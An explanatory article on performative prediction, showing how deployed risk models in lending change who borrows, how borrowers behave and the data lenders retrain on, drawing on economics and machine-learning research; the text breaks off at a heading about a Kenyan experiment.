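# How deployed AI systems change the people they serve and the data they learn from, in lending, insurance and emergency triage

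## What changes when a prediction model is put to use

Banks, insurers and hospitals use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, crash a car or deteriorate in a waiting room. Staff or software then use the estimate to approve or refuse the loan, set the premium, or send one patient through ahead of another. These decisions change people's circumstances, sometimes their behaviour, and the records the organisation will use to train its next model. *Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the data or outcomes it is about once someone acts on it. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a performative utterance performs an action instead of describing one, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise".

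### From past records to a decision

A lender that wants a model to predict defaults starts with its old loans. For each loan it has *features*, what it knew about the borrower at the time (income, debts, payment history), and a *label*, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict (whether the borrower defaulted). Training searches for the parameters, the numbers inside the model, that minimize a loss function, which measures the gap between the model's predictions and the labels.

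A flexible model can match its training records almost perfectly by fitting chance patterns in them, so the lender runs a *held-out test*, measuring the model's loss on records kept out of training. The lender then adds a *decision rule*, which turns each prediction into an action. The rule is usually a threshold, such as approving everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, draw the whole process as a block diagram. A person from the population has some real capacity to repay, which nobody observes directly, so the model relies on features that reflect it imperfectly. The model's prediction leads to a decision, and after a delay the features and the outcome are added to the dataset for the next round of training.

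Good results on held-out data are a reason to trust a model on new applicants only if those applicants resemble the old ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this an unspoken stability assumption and illustrates its failure with a tax. In 1696 William III, whose subjects disliked the idea of an income tax, taxed houses by their number of windows, a sensible proxy for wealth. The number of windows would presumably have predicted wealth well in a held-out test on the houses of 1695. But people responded to the tax by bricking up windows, which weakened the correlation between windows and wealth. One row of houses in Edinburgh had no bedroom windows.

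### Shift from outside and shift from the model

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Much of it is unrelated to the model. A recession raises defaults among borrowers who looked safe, and an epidemic fills an emergency department with patients whose coughs have a different likely cause from last winter's. Both would have happened even if the model had never been used, whereas people bricked up their windows because of the tax.

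Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call shifts with outside causes exogenous and shifts caused by the model endogenous. They also separate two forms of endogenous shift. A triage system may change which patients turn up, while a given symptom still predicts the same outcomes. With a readmission model, the hospital follows up patients with high scores and some of them stay well as a result, so the same features now go with a different outcome. An organisation could partly handle the triage case by reweighting its old records, but in the readmission case those records describe a relationship that no longer holds.

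In practice, the outside and inside causes occur together. A lender that introduces a model three months before a recession will see its losses rise, and it cannot tell from the monthly figures alone how much of the rise is due to the recession and how much to the model.

### D(θ) and performative risk

The symbol θ stands for a model's parameters and, loosely, for the model itself. A distribution D is the population of feature-and-label pairs from which records come. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, made D depend on the model. It uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after an organisation deploys θ.

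Write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of model θ on distribution D, and φ for whatever model or practice was in force before. Ordinary test loss is then an estimate of Risk(θ, D(φ)), the new model on the old world's data. *Performative risk* is the expected loss of θ on the data that θ itself brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, rewrite this as a sum:

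PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The held-out test estimates the first term. The bracket is the change in loss that deployment causes. The old records predate any deployment of θ, and this causes most of the problems with testing in advance.

An invented example shows how much the bracket can matter. Suppose a lender has charged everyone the same interest rate, and 10 in 100 applicants with short credit histories default. A new model gives each of them a 10% risk, which is correct at that rate. With squared error as the loss, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, the expected test loss on this group is 0.09. But the lender now charges a higher rate to anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%, and at that rate 15 in 100 default because the instalments are larger. The model still predicts 10%, so the expected loss after deployment is 0.13.

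Two models that predict 5% and 15% for these applicants are each wrong about the old records by five points, so the held-out test gives them the same loss, 0.0925. In use, the 5% model leaves people on the ordinary rate, where 10 in 100 still default, and its loss stays at 0.0925. The 15% model puts them on the higher rate, where 15 in 100 default. Its prediction is then exactly right, but its loss rises to 0.1275 because individual defaults are harder to predict at 15 in 100 than at 10 in 100. The model with the lowest loss in the test has the highest loss in use. The effect of interest rates on defaults is a standard example in the field. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a lender whose more optimistic model leads to more low-interest loans, which some borrowers who had looked risky are then able to repay.

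A model can reach a low performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning fits the model to the world as it is, while steering changes the world so that the model's predictions fit it better. Steering happened to help the borrowers in the example, but a low performative risk doesn't guarantee that, because it measures only accuracy. A hospital that withdrew treatment from every patient its mortality model gave a poor prognosis would make that model very accurate. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, though the predictions that achieve this are often undesirable.

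The notation also holds the decision rule fixed, although the same model would produce different data with a threshold of 20% instead of 8%. In the basic form, deploying θ yields D(θ) regardless of what came before. This describes credit poorly, because a default stays on a person's file for years. Later work has added versions that account for this history.

### Where deployment acts

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and found that decisions feed back into five parts of their diagram. This section merges two of these, the person's real characteristics and the features that stand in for them, because that is simpler for lending, insurance and triage. That leaves four things that deployment affects: who comes forward, how they behave, what the organisation does to them, and whose outcomes it records.

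When a lender raises its rates, the safest applicants may borrow elsewhere while those with no other offer stay. Economists call this *adverse selection*, where a price or offer attracts or keeps people who are riskier than the provider can see. The lender's model may be accurate for the people who used to apply but not for those who apply now.

People who do come forward change their behaviour. A driver whose insurer records hard braking may brake more gently. This is a *monitoring effect*, a change in behaviour caused by being measured. *Moral hazard* occurs when people take more risk, or less care, because of the terms of their contract, whether or not anyone measures them. For example, a driver with full cover may worry less about where to park. People can also change the features a model uses without changing their risk. A loan applicant who shifts a debt off the books for a week looks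 safer but is just as likely to default as before.

The organisation's own response to a prediction can also change the outcome it records. Suppose a nurse sees a high triage score and gets the patient to a doctor sooner, and the patient survives. The nurse needed the score to estimate the *untreated risk*, the chance of a bad outcome if no one takes special action, but the survival label in the hospital's file records how the patient fared with treatment.

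Finally, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Outcomes that are known only for the people who were accepted are called *selective labels*. Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes with methods called *reject inference*.

A single decision can act in several of these places at once. A higher interest rate drives away some safe applicants and makes the loan harder to repay for those who accept it. Both effects raise the default rate, and they look the same in the lender's records.

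Once the organisation retrains on such records, it creates a *feedback loop*, in which a model's decisions shape the data used to train the next model. (Whether repeated retraining settles down or drifts depends on mathematical conditions.) The loop can start from good outcomes, such as fewer crashes because drivers brake more gently, or the survival of the patient whom the nurse moved forward. But a model trained on the triage records without accounting for the nurse's intervention will associate that patient's symptoms with survival and give the next such patient a lower score.

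Fybish and Susnjak describe two hospital models whose predictions can change the outcomes they predict. A high readmission score prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission, so the prediction negates itself. A routine accuracy check then counts it as an error, even though it helped the patient. A high mortality score can fulfil itself if it prompts doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The check counts that prediction as correct, even if treatment would have saved the patient.

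### The older problem in economics

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was forecasting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Their argument applies to a published forecast that is a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. A graph can show the result that each possible forecast would cause. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal line where forecast and result are equal. A forecast at that point comes true even after everyone has read it. The argument shows that such a forecast exists, but it does not show whether anyone would want it to come true.

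Two later ideas are better known. Charles Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), begins in the early 1970s, when central banks trying to control inflation each picked a measure of the money supply as a target, choosing the one with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash would explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. This led Goodhart to propose his law at a conference in Sydney that year: a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it for control. Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 rewording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

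Goodhart calls the original a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, so it would be a mistake to rely on it as evidence. The steadiest of several series will probably become somewhat less steady after it is chosen, by chance alone. Comparing the measures the banks chose with those they passed over is still useful, because both went through the same oil shock.

The *Lucas critique* has more theory behind it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting does not show that it can predict what will happen under a new policy. His best-known case is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In Lucas's account, producers make more when prices turn out higher than they expected, because they cannot tell at once whether only their own product's price has risen or all prices have. While inflation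 policy stays the same, the data show a stable relation that a government might hope to exploit. If the government raises inflation permanently, people come to expect it and output returns to its trend. Lucas wrote the parameters of people's behaviour as a function of policy, θ(λ), much as D(θ) writes the data as a function of the model, although θ stands for behaviour in the first expression and the model in the second.

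Perdomo and colleagues brought this dependence into the standard mathematics of machine learning. Their setting differs from the economists' in ways that matter for a bank or a hospital. The predictions concern individuals, whereas Morgenstern considered one forecast for a whole economy. Deployment can change people's features as well as their outcomes. The theory also does not assume that a perfect prediction was available to begin with.

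It is also wider than Goodhart's law, at least in Strathern's version, which brings to mind people gaming a measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues point to navigation software that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest. Those drivers aren't manipulating anything, and neither is the borrower who defaults because the instalments went up.

The Lucas critique also applies to lending, where it was the lenders who changed their behaviour. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, when lenders increasingly bundled their loans and sold them to investors. The investors saw only certain reported characteristics of each borrower, so lenders had a reason to make loans that rated well on those characteristics, even where something unreported, such as a large upcoming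 expense, suggested trouble. As lenders sold more of their loans, interest rates on new loans depended increasingly on credit scores and on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Because lenders had stopped asking about other information, a borrower with a given credit score in 2006 was no longer the same risk as a borrower with that score in 1997, and default models fitted to the earlier loans did not account for the change. This is a mixed case, because the growth of the investor market was an outside event for any one model, but the mechanism is the one Lucas described. In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a summary of the research, Rajan said, "When incentives change, the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes".

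## Lending: how an offer changes who borrows

The subprime lenders of 1997 to 2006 changed how they selected borrowers. Because people choose where to borrow, a new interest rate or a competitor's new model can also change who takes a lender's loans, even if the lender's own model stays the same.

George Akerlof described the basic mechanism in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Sellers know whether their car is good but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though many buyers and sellers could have agreed on a price if both had known each car's quality.

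Borrowers know more than the lender about their own risk of default, and a high interest rate drives the safer ones away. Suppose a bank can't tell its loan applicants apart, but half have a 4% chance of default and half have a 12% chance, so 8 in 100 default overall. For simplicity, assume that everyone borrows for a year, defaulters repay nothing, and the bank has no other costs. The bank breaks even at the interest rate r where 0.92 × (1 + r) = 1, which is 8.7%. At that rate, it gains about 4.3 on every 100 it lends to safe borrowers, which covers its loss of about 4.3 on every 100 it lends to risky ones.

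Suppose the bank now raises its rate to make a profit. Safe borrowers are the first to find the loan too expensive, because they are almost certain to pay the interest, while risky borrowers have a fair chance of never paying it. Say the safe borrowers won't accept a rate above 10%. At 10% the bank earns 1.2% on its money. At 11% it has only risky borrowers and loses 2.3%. It would have to charge 15% to earn 1.2% again.

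Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss argued in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981) that a bank may do best to hold its interest rate just below the point where safe borrowers leave, and to turn some applicants away, including people who would pay more. They also argued that a higher rate creates moral hazard by pushing borrowers towards riskier projects.

### A rival with a better model

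A credit-scoring model reduces the problem, because the lender can sort applicants into bands by predicted risk and charge each band its own rate. Borrowers within a band can still select themselves based on risks the model misses. Suppose the group above is one band of a bank's model, where everyone has a predicted default risk of 8% and pays 8.7% interest. In the held-out test, 8% of the band defaults, as predicted, so the bank has no reason to worry.

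A rival then launches a model that can tell the two halves apart, and offers the safe half loans at 6%. This is profitable because the rival breaks even on these borrowers at 4.2%. They switch to save 2.7 points. The first bank has kept the same model, rate and decision rule, but its band now defaults at 12%, so it loses about 4.3% on its loans. To break even on the remaining borrowers, it has to charge 13.6%.

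In practice, habit keeps some customers from leaving. If only half of the safe borrowers leave, the band's default rate is 9.3% and the bank loses about 1.4% per loan. But raising its rate to the new break-even point of 10.3% gives the remaining safe borrowers another reason to leave, as in Akerlof's car market.

The bank's data now depend on its competitor's model as well as its own, which the notation D(θ) leaves out. Retraining will make the bank's predictions accurate again, because the new records show a default rate of 12% and the new model will predict it. But retraining won't help a safe borrower who can't borrow from the competitor. The bank will quote that person 13.6% for a loan on which it would break even at 4.2%, and it will have few recent records of similar people to reveal the mistake.

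A lender can suffer adverse selection even when its borrowers have no private information about their own risk. Akerlof's sellers knew the quality of their cars, but in this example the rival's model sorts the borrowers, who just take the cheaper offer. *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025) builds a theory of credit markets this way. Its borrowers all look for the lowest rate and, on the main reading of the model, don't know whether they are good risks.

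### The winner's curse

The rival's model in that example was perfect, but two lenders with equally imperfect models can also harm each other. Auction economists call this the *winner's curse*, because the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value. In lending, the winner is the lender whose offer the borrower accepts. Chu and Wei (2024), in *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition*, explain that when a lender wins a borrower, other lenders have probably seen something bad and said no.

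Suppose Bank A and Bank B consider the same 100 applicants, 50 safe (4% default risk) and 50 risky (12%). Each bank's model classifies 80% of each type correctly, and the two models make their mistakes independently. Bank A's model classes 50 people as safe, 40 correctly and 10 wrongly. In a held-out test, this group would default at 5.6%, so Bank A expects to break even at an interest rate of 5.9%.

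Suppose Bank B now offers a slightly lower rate to everyone its own model classes as safe. From A's group of 50, B takes 32 of the safe borrowers and 2 of the risky ones. That leaves A with 8 safe and 8 risky borrowers, who default at 8%. This is the same rate as for the original 100 applicants, so A's model no longer lowers its default rate. At 5.9% interest, A loses about 2.5% per loan. Its model still classifies the full set of applicants as accurately as it did in the test, but the people who accept A's offer are the ones B turned down.

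If Bank B improves its model from 80% to 90% accuracy and nothing else changes, it takes 36 of the safe borrowers and 1 of the risky ones. Bank A keeps 4 safe and 9 risky borrowers, and its default rate rises to 9.5% and its loss to about 4.2% per loan.

A would soon respond. In Chu and Wei's model, neither lender can settle on a fixed rate, because the other would undercut it, so both vary their offers at random. When the two lenders are about equally good at judging applicants, both lend to everyone who passes their checks, and both make a profit. When one is much better, the less informed lender makes no profit on average and sometimes refuses people who passed its own checks, so a refusal may depend more on the competitor's model than on the applicant.

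### What happens to everyone else when one lender improves

Chu and Wei use this result to ask whether borrowers gain when a *fintech* lender enters a market with two banks. A fintech lender operates online and judges applicants from new kinds of data. Each bank is best at judging borrowers who live nearby, while the fintech lender is equally accurate everywhere. Its arrival gives every borrower one more chance of a loan, but it also makes the banks more cautious. The more distant bank stops making offers. If the fintech lender judges borrowers better than the nearer bank does, the nearer bank may start refusing people who passed its checks.

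For good borrowers close to their bank, the extra chance matters more and access to credit improves. Good borrowers far from their bank can become less likely to get a loan, which counts against the common claim that new data will help exactly the people whom banks judge badly. Still, interest rates in the model mostly fall, and in most cases a larger share of lending goes to people who can repay.

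Farboodi and colleagues reach different conclusions, largely because they make a different assumption about lenders' errors. Chu and Wei treat the bank's and the newcomer's errors as independent. In Farboodi and colleagues' main model, the errors are *nested*, meaning that a better lender recognises every good borrower that a worse lender recognises, plus some others, and any bad borrower who fools the better lender also fools the worse one.

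Suppose a strong lender would accept 45 of the same 50 safe applicants and 5 of the 50 risky ones. A weak lender would accept 40 of those 45 safe applicants and 10 risky ones, including the 5 the strong lender would accept. If the weak lender goes first and lends to everyone it accepts, the strong lender is left with 5 safe borrowers and no risky ones. If the strong lender goes first, the weak lender is left with 5 risky borrowers and no safe ones. Lenders therefore prefer to come after weaker competitors, who take some of the bad risks, and before stronger ones.

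In the market that results, people who are easy to assess borrow at a low, uniform rate. Good borrowers who are harder to assess pay more, to lenders who have spent heavily on screening. Lenders who don't screen at all charge everyone a very high rate, the highest in the market. That rate depends on which borrowers the other lenders have not served. Farboodi and colleagues compare these lenders to loan sharks and high-rate credit cards.

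Open banking, which lets customers share their bank records with other lenders, can make credit more expensive for the people who find it hardest to get, even though it is meant to widen access. If the shared data cover only the borrowers who are easiest to assess, the new lenders are poor at telling good borrowers from bad. They take on many bad risks by mistake, which improves the pool of borrowers left behind and lowers the top interest rate. If the data cover a wider range of people, the new lenders can pick mostly good borrowers, so the remaining pool gets worse and the top rate rises.

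Artificial intelligence that helps lenders judge the hardest cases has the opposite effect in this model. The new lenders compete directly with those that don't screen, which then cut their rates. But the paper, which its authors mark as preliminary, studies only the short run, in which existing lenders have already raised their money and have to lend it to someone. Their remaining customers are worse risks than before, so if these lenders had time to withdraw some of the money, they might not cut their rates.

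A lender with a better model won't necessarily have fewer defaults. Li and Shimer (2025), in *Screening with Price and Data*, fit a model of the loan market to Upstart, an American online lender that uses applicants' education and employment history as well as their credit records. They then change the quality of the lender's data in the model and recalculate everything else. They measure data quality by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good borrower gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one, which would be 50% if scores were assigned at random.

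| Lender in Li and Shimer's model | AUC | Applicants approved | Interest rate | Default risk of the last borrower accepted | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional bank | 60.4% | 9.6% | 20.8% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Upstart | 66.1% | 24.5% | 22.0% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| E-commerce lender | 73.6% | 43.7% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 3.7% |

Li and Shimer set up the model using Upstart's actual approval rate, interest rate and default rate. The other two rows are the model's predictions, and the risk of the last borrower accepted follows from the loan prices Li and Shimer report.

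Good applicants will accept a higher rate from a lender that is more likely to approve them, so a lender with better data can charge more. The higher rate brings in more profit on each repaid loan, which makes it worthwhile to accept riskier people at the cut-off. With better data, the typical accepted borrower is also much safer than the one at the cut-off. Going from the bank to Upstart, defaults rise because the riskier cut-off has a slightly larger effect than the better sorting, but they fall from Upstart to the e-commerce lender, where the better sorting has the larger effect.

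These differences are small and come from a simulation, so the exact figures are not forecasts. But they show why default rates are a poor way to compare models, because a lender with a better model may choose to lend to more people, which can raise its default rate. The calculation assumes that borrowers' other options stay the same, so it cannot measure the harm to competitors that Chu and Wei, and Farboodi and colleagues, describe.

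### Applicants who come back

A lender can also draw conclusions from the fact that someone is still looking for a loan. *Learning How To Borrow in a Fintech World* (Günsberg and Kuhnen, 2026) studies Sortter, the largest online loan marketplace in Finland. An applicant fills in one form, and up to about 20 lenders respond within a minute or two, each using its own machine-learning model. The data cover about 730,000 applications by more than 200,000 people between 2019 and 2024. Only 29% of the applications brought any offer.

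Different lenders often offered the same person very different rates, partly because some lenders charge everyone more. Differences between lenders account for about a quarter of all the variation in interest rates. Borrowers can therefore save money by shopping around, which looks free on Sortter because applying again takes minutes and leaves no mark in the national credit register.

Lenders, however, made fewer offers to people who had applied before, examined them more closely and charged them higher rates. Günsberg and Kuhnen call this dynamic adverse selection. A returning applicant may have failed to get an offer last time, or failed the income check that follows an offer, so lenders treat a repeat application as a bad sign. This is like the winner's curse, except that the refusals happened in the past instead of at a competing bank. The inference may well be right on average, but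 it also penalises careful borrowers who only wanted to compare prices.

The Finnish data may also show what happens when lenders know less about applicants. Until December 2022, a default stayed on a person's credit record for years after they had paid the debt. From then on, the register removed it as soon as they paid, so some people who had defaulted looked the same to lenders as people who never had. The share of applications that led to an offer fell from about 37% in the year to mid-2022 to about 20% by the end of 2023.

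Günsberg and Kuhnen suggest that lenders became more cautious because they could no longer see some of the risk, which would have hurt safe applicants too. This is plausible, but interest rates and the number of applications were also rising quickly, and either could have made offers scarcer.

### An experiment with the price of a loan

Lenders normally charge riskier people more, so a link between high rates and defaults does not show that high rates attract riskier borrowers. A large Chinese online lending platform avoided this problem in early 2018 by setting rates at random. *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2021) analyses the results.

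The platform picked about 11,000 people whom it had already approved for a 12-month loan, typically of around $900. It offered half of them the usual terms, with total borrowing costs of 36% of the loan, and offered the other half a cut of about 40%, to 21.5%. Of those offered the usual terms, 58% took the loan, compared with 65% of those offered the cheaper one. The platform lost about 13% of the promised payments on the expensive loans and 11% on the cheaper ones. Each 10-point increase in borrowing costs reduced take-up by 4.3 points and raised losses by about 1 point.

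People who borrow at a higher rate are worse customers on average, but the experiment cannot separate adverse selection from the effect of the higher rate on the people who accepted it. DeFusco and colleagues count that whole effect as moral hazard, even when the borrower runs out of money.

To separate the two, the platform would have had to change some people's rates after they had accepted. Suppose it had unexpectedly given the cheaper rate to a random half of those who took the expensive loan. Both halves would have agreed to the same offer, so any difference in their losses would have been moral hazard. The platform set its rates before people decided, so this comparison isn't available.

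The averages suggest that moral hazard explains part of the difference in losses between the two prices, though rounding and chance make the figures imprecise. Out of every 100 people, 58 would take the loan at the high price, and presumably at the low price too. If the price had no effect on their repayment, the platform would lose 13% on their loans at either price. But losses averaged 11% across all 65 people who would take the low-price loan, so losses on the other 7 would have to be negative.

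DeFusco and colleagues also estimated how much this harms the market as a whole. They estimated that competing lenders would charge 30.4%, a rate that just covers their average cost across everyone who accepts. The efficient rate, which would produce the greatest total benefit to borrowers and lenders together, is much lower at 8.5%, because the extra people a cheaper loan attracts cost less to serve than those already borrowing. No lender could offer that rate without a subsidy, since funds and administration alone cost an estimated 14% of each loan.

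Despite the gap of 22 points, the estimated welfare loss is only 0.8% of the loan amount, or about $7 per applicant, because these borrowers do not respond much to price. About 61 in 100 would borrow at the competitive rate and 70 in 100 at the efficient one, so the high price keeps only 9 or 10 people in 100 from a loan that would have been worth making. If moral hazard is present, the true loss is smaller than estimated.

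This is good evidence against the idea that hidden risk must severely damage a credit market, but the estimate of the efficient rate relies on extending a straight line well beyond the data, to 13 percentage points below the lowest rate the platform tried. The loss was roughly twice the overall figure for applicants with lower credit scores. It would also be larger where borrowers are more sensitive to price. DeFusco and colleagues calculate that it would be about 5% of the loan if demand responded as strongly as one study found for Italian consumer loans.

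Welfare loss in this sense also counts only the worthwhile loans that nobody makes. In the example of the divided score band, the rate for the risky half of borrowers rises from 8.7% to 13.6%. If they all keep borrowing, the welfare loss is zero, although each borrower is worse off. The experiment changed one lender's price at random and did not test what happens to a lender when a better-informed competitor takes its safest customers.

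### Defaults at banks that adopted the new tools

*Fintech Innovations in Banking* (Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, studies large American banks that formed partnerships with technology firms such as Plaid and Fiserv. These firms give banks extra data on applicants, including income and bank transactions, and software for using it. The paper compares loans each bank made shortly before a partnership with loans it made three to nine months afterwards, and follows them for two years. It concentrates on *nonprime* borrowers, those with a credit score below 660 or no score.

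Nonprime mortgage defaults fell after the partnerships, and the banks got better at matching interest rates to risk. After controlling for the usual risk factors, rates fell for nonprime borrowers who went on to repay and rose for those who went on to default. This is what one would expect if the banks had learned to distinguish between borrowers with similar credit scores but different risks of default.

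The credit card results are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on one bank. Across all the banks, the odds that a nonprime cardholder with a credit score would default rose by about 17%. Jagtiani and colleagues report that defaults declined among people without a credit score, but their estimates imply a smaller rise for this group, of about 5%. When they left out one bank with an unusual strategy, the odds of default fell by about 3% instead. That bank accounted for more than three-quarters of the nonprime cards in the sample.

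The banks also raised credit limits for nonprime customers after the partnerships, by about 8% for those with scores and more for those without. Higher limits let people run up larger debts, so a rise in card defaults does not necessarily mean that the banks had attracted or chosen riskier customers. It was similarly hard in the Chinese experiment to separate the effect of who borrows from the effect of the loan terms. The partnership study also has no comparison group of banks without partnerships, so it cannot rule out that defaults would have changed anyway.

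It also doesn't follow the competitors, where the theory predicts most of the harm. For evidence on them, Chu and Wei cite 2019 work by Cornaggia, Wolfe and Yoo on online platforms that match borrowers with investors. As these platforms grew, commercial banks made fewer personal loans and the quality of those loans fell, especially at small banks. Both changes would be explained if the banks lost their safest customers to the platforms, or if they relaxed their standards to keep business.

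## Lending: how borrowers respond to being scored

Borrowers who stay with a lender can also respond by changing the information its model uses, and sometimes their real chance of repaying. The score itself can make repayment easier or harder. How a loan ends goes on the borrower's record and affects the next lender's decision.

### Changing what the model sees

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between a "Jury", here the lender, and a "Contestant", here the applicant. The lender publishes its decision rule, and the applicant may then alter their features before the lender applies it. The applicant's payoff is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus an amount that depends on how they altered their features. An applicant who would otherwise be rejected will therefore alter their features if some change that gets them accepted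 reduces their payoff by less than 2. The lender aims to make the decision that was correct for the applicant's original features.

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a credit score above 600. Approval is worth $200 to each applicant, and each extra point costs $10 in time or fees, so applicants will raise their scores if they need fewer than 20 points to be approved. If the lender sets its cut-off at 600, it also approves everyone who started between 580 and 600. It can correct this by raising the cut-off to 620. The people who get past 620 are the ones who started above 600, so the lender approves the people it wanted to, although many of their scores are inflated.

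An applicant with a starting score of 605 used to get the loan without spending anything to raise their score, but now has to spend about $150. Someone with less money or spare time might have to spend $20 a point. They would need $300 to get a loan worth $200 to them, so they go without. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows more generally that making a classifier harder to game widens the gap between what it costs disadvantaged and advantaged groups.

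The lender also has to know what each change costs the borrower. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, like the price per point in the example. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a locally optimal rule, one that small changes can't improve, is hard to find.

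Many lenders keep their rules secret instead. But rules leak, and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a news story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender for months. Once he had worked out its algorithm, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

### Looking safer and being safer

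The game assumes that altering a feature never alters the person's real risk. Hardt and colleagues give the example of parents who hear that a school counts the books in applicants' homes and fill the attic with unread ones. But some responses to scoring are real improvements, which a lender has no reason to discourage. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, telling some of them that they could look up their FICO score, the standard American credit score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose.

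Borrowers can fake some features more easily than others. Rajan and Xiong (2024), in *Data Regulation in Credit Markets*, contrast a record of utility payments, which a borrower can improve only by changing their habits, with the device they apply from. An Android user can pass as an iPhone user by applying on someone else's iPhone.

Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, analyze how borrowers' manipulation of their data changes a lender's formula for predicting repayment. The lender first learns, from the records of people who had no reason to manipulate them, that the chance of repayment depends on a + bx, where x is some feature, a is the intercept and b is the slope. It then publishes the formula, and new borrowers can inflate x at a cost. When the lender refits the formula to the new records, the intercept, the slope or both are lower than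 before, unless the true slope is zero. In that case x never predicted repayment, so inflating it doesn't change the formula.

Suppose an applicant's chance of repaying a loan is 70% plus 2 percentage points for each month of expenses they have saved. If every applicant claims two months more than they have, someone who reports five months really has three, and their chance of repaying is 76% instead of the predicted 80%. The lender only has to lower the intercept from 70% to 66% to make its predictions as accurate as before. But if only half the applicants exaggerate, a report of five months may come from an honest applicant with an 80% chance of repaying or an exaggerator with a 76% chance, and the lender can't distinguish between them by adjusting the formula.

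Uneven manipulation therefore causes the lasting damage, and manipulation is usually uneven. In Gamba and Hennessy's model, the riskiest borrowers are the most tempted to manipulate, because the same increase in predicted repayment lowers the break-even interest rate more when predicted repayment is low. If defaulters repay nothing and the lender has no other costs, raising the predicted chance of repayment from 70% to 74% cuts the rate by 7.7 percentage points, while raising it from 86% to 90% cuts it by 5.2.

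The lender should therefore give a weak predictor less weight than the clean records justify, so that fewer people bother to fake it. It may do better to give a strong predictor more weight than the records justify, so that everyone fakes it, and then subtract the same amount from everybody. Overweighting works only if each person can exaggerate by the same fixed amount. Its advantage disappears if faking gets gradually harder the more a person exaggerates.

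### Loan requests rewritten by ChatGPT

Language models make it almost effortless for borrowers to manipulate what they write about themselves. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) studies the likely effect on Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to each other. Borrowers there used to write a description of themselves and their plans, which lenders read alongside the credit data. The descriptions carried soft information, the economists' term for clues to a borrower's reliability that don't appear in the financial figures.

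In a counterfactual study, Cong and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions in 231,144 loan requests from April 2007 to October 2008 to make them better written and more likely to attract money. They then trained a model to imitate the lenders' decisions and applied it to the new texts. If the lenders had gone on deciding as before, approval rates would have risen by up to 6.5 percentage points for some groups of borrowers. The false positive rate (how often bad loans get funded) would have more than doubled, rising by 8.3 points, and the lenders' return on investment would have fallen from 23.9% to 14.5%.

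Cong and colleagues then retrained the lenders' model on the rewritten requests. The retrained model relied more on the financial figures, and the lenders' return recovered to 20.6%. The remaining loss fits Gamba and Hennessy's account, because ChatGPT made the descriptions more alike and so destroyed some of the information in them. If it had improved every description by the same amount, lenders could have discounted for it and lost nothing.

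Prosper no longer uses these descriptions, and the loans date from a financial crisis (35% of the funded ones defaulted), so a lender today would not see the same returns. The direction of the effect is easier to believe. Writing with ChatGPT takes so little effort that every borrower in the study's simulated market ends up using it.

### An experiment with real people in Kenya

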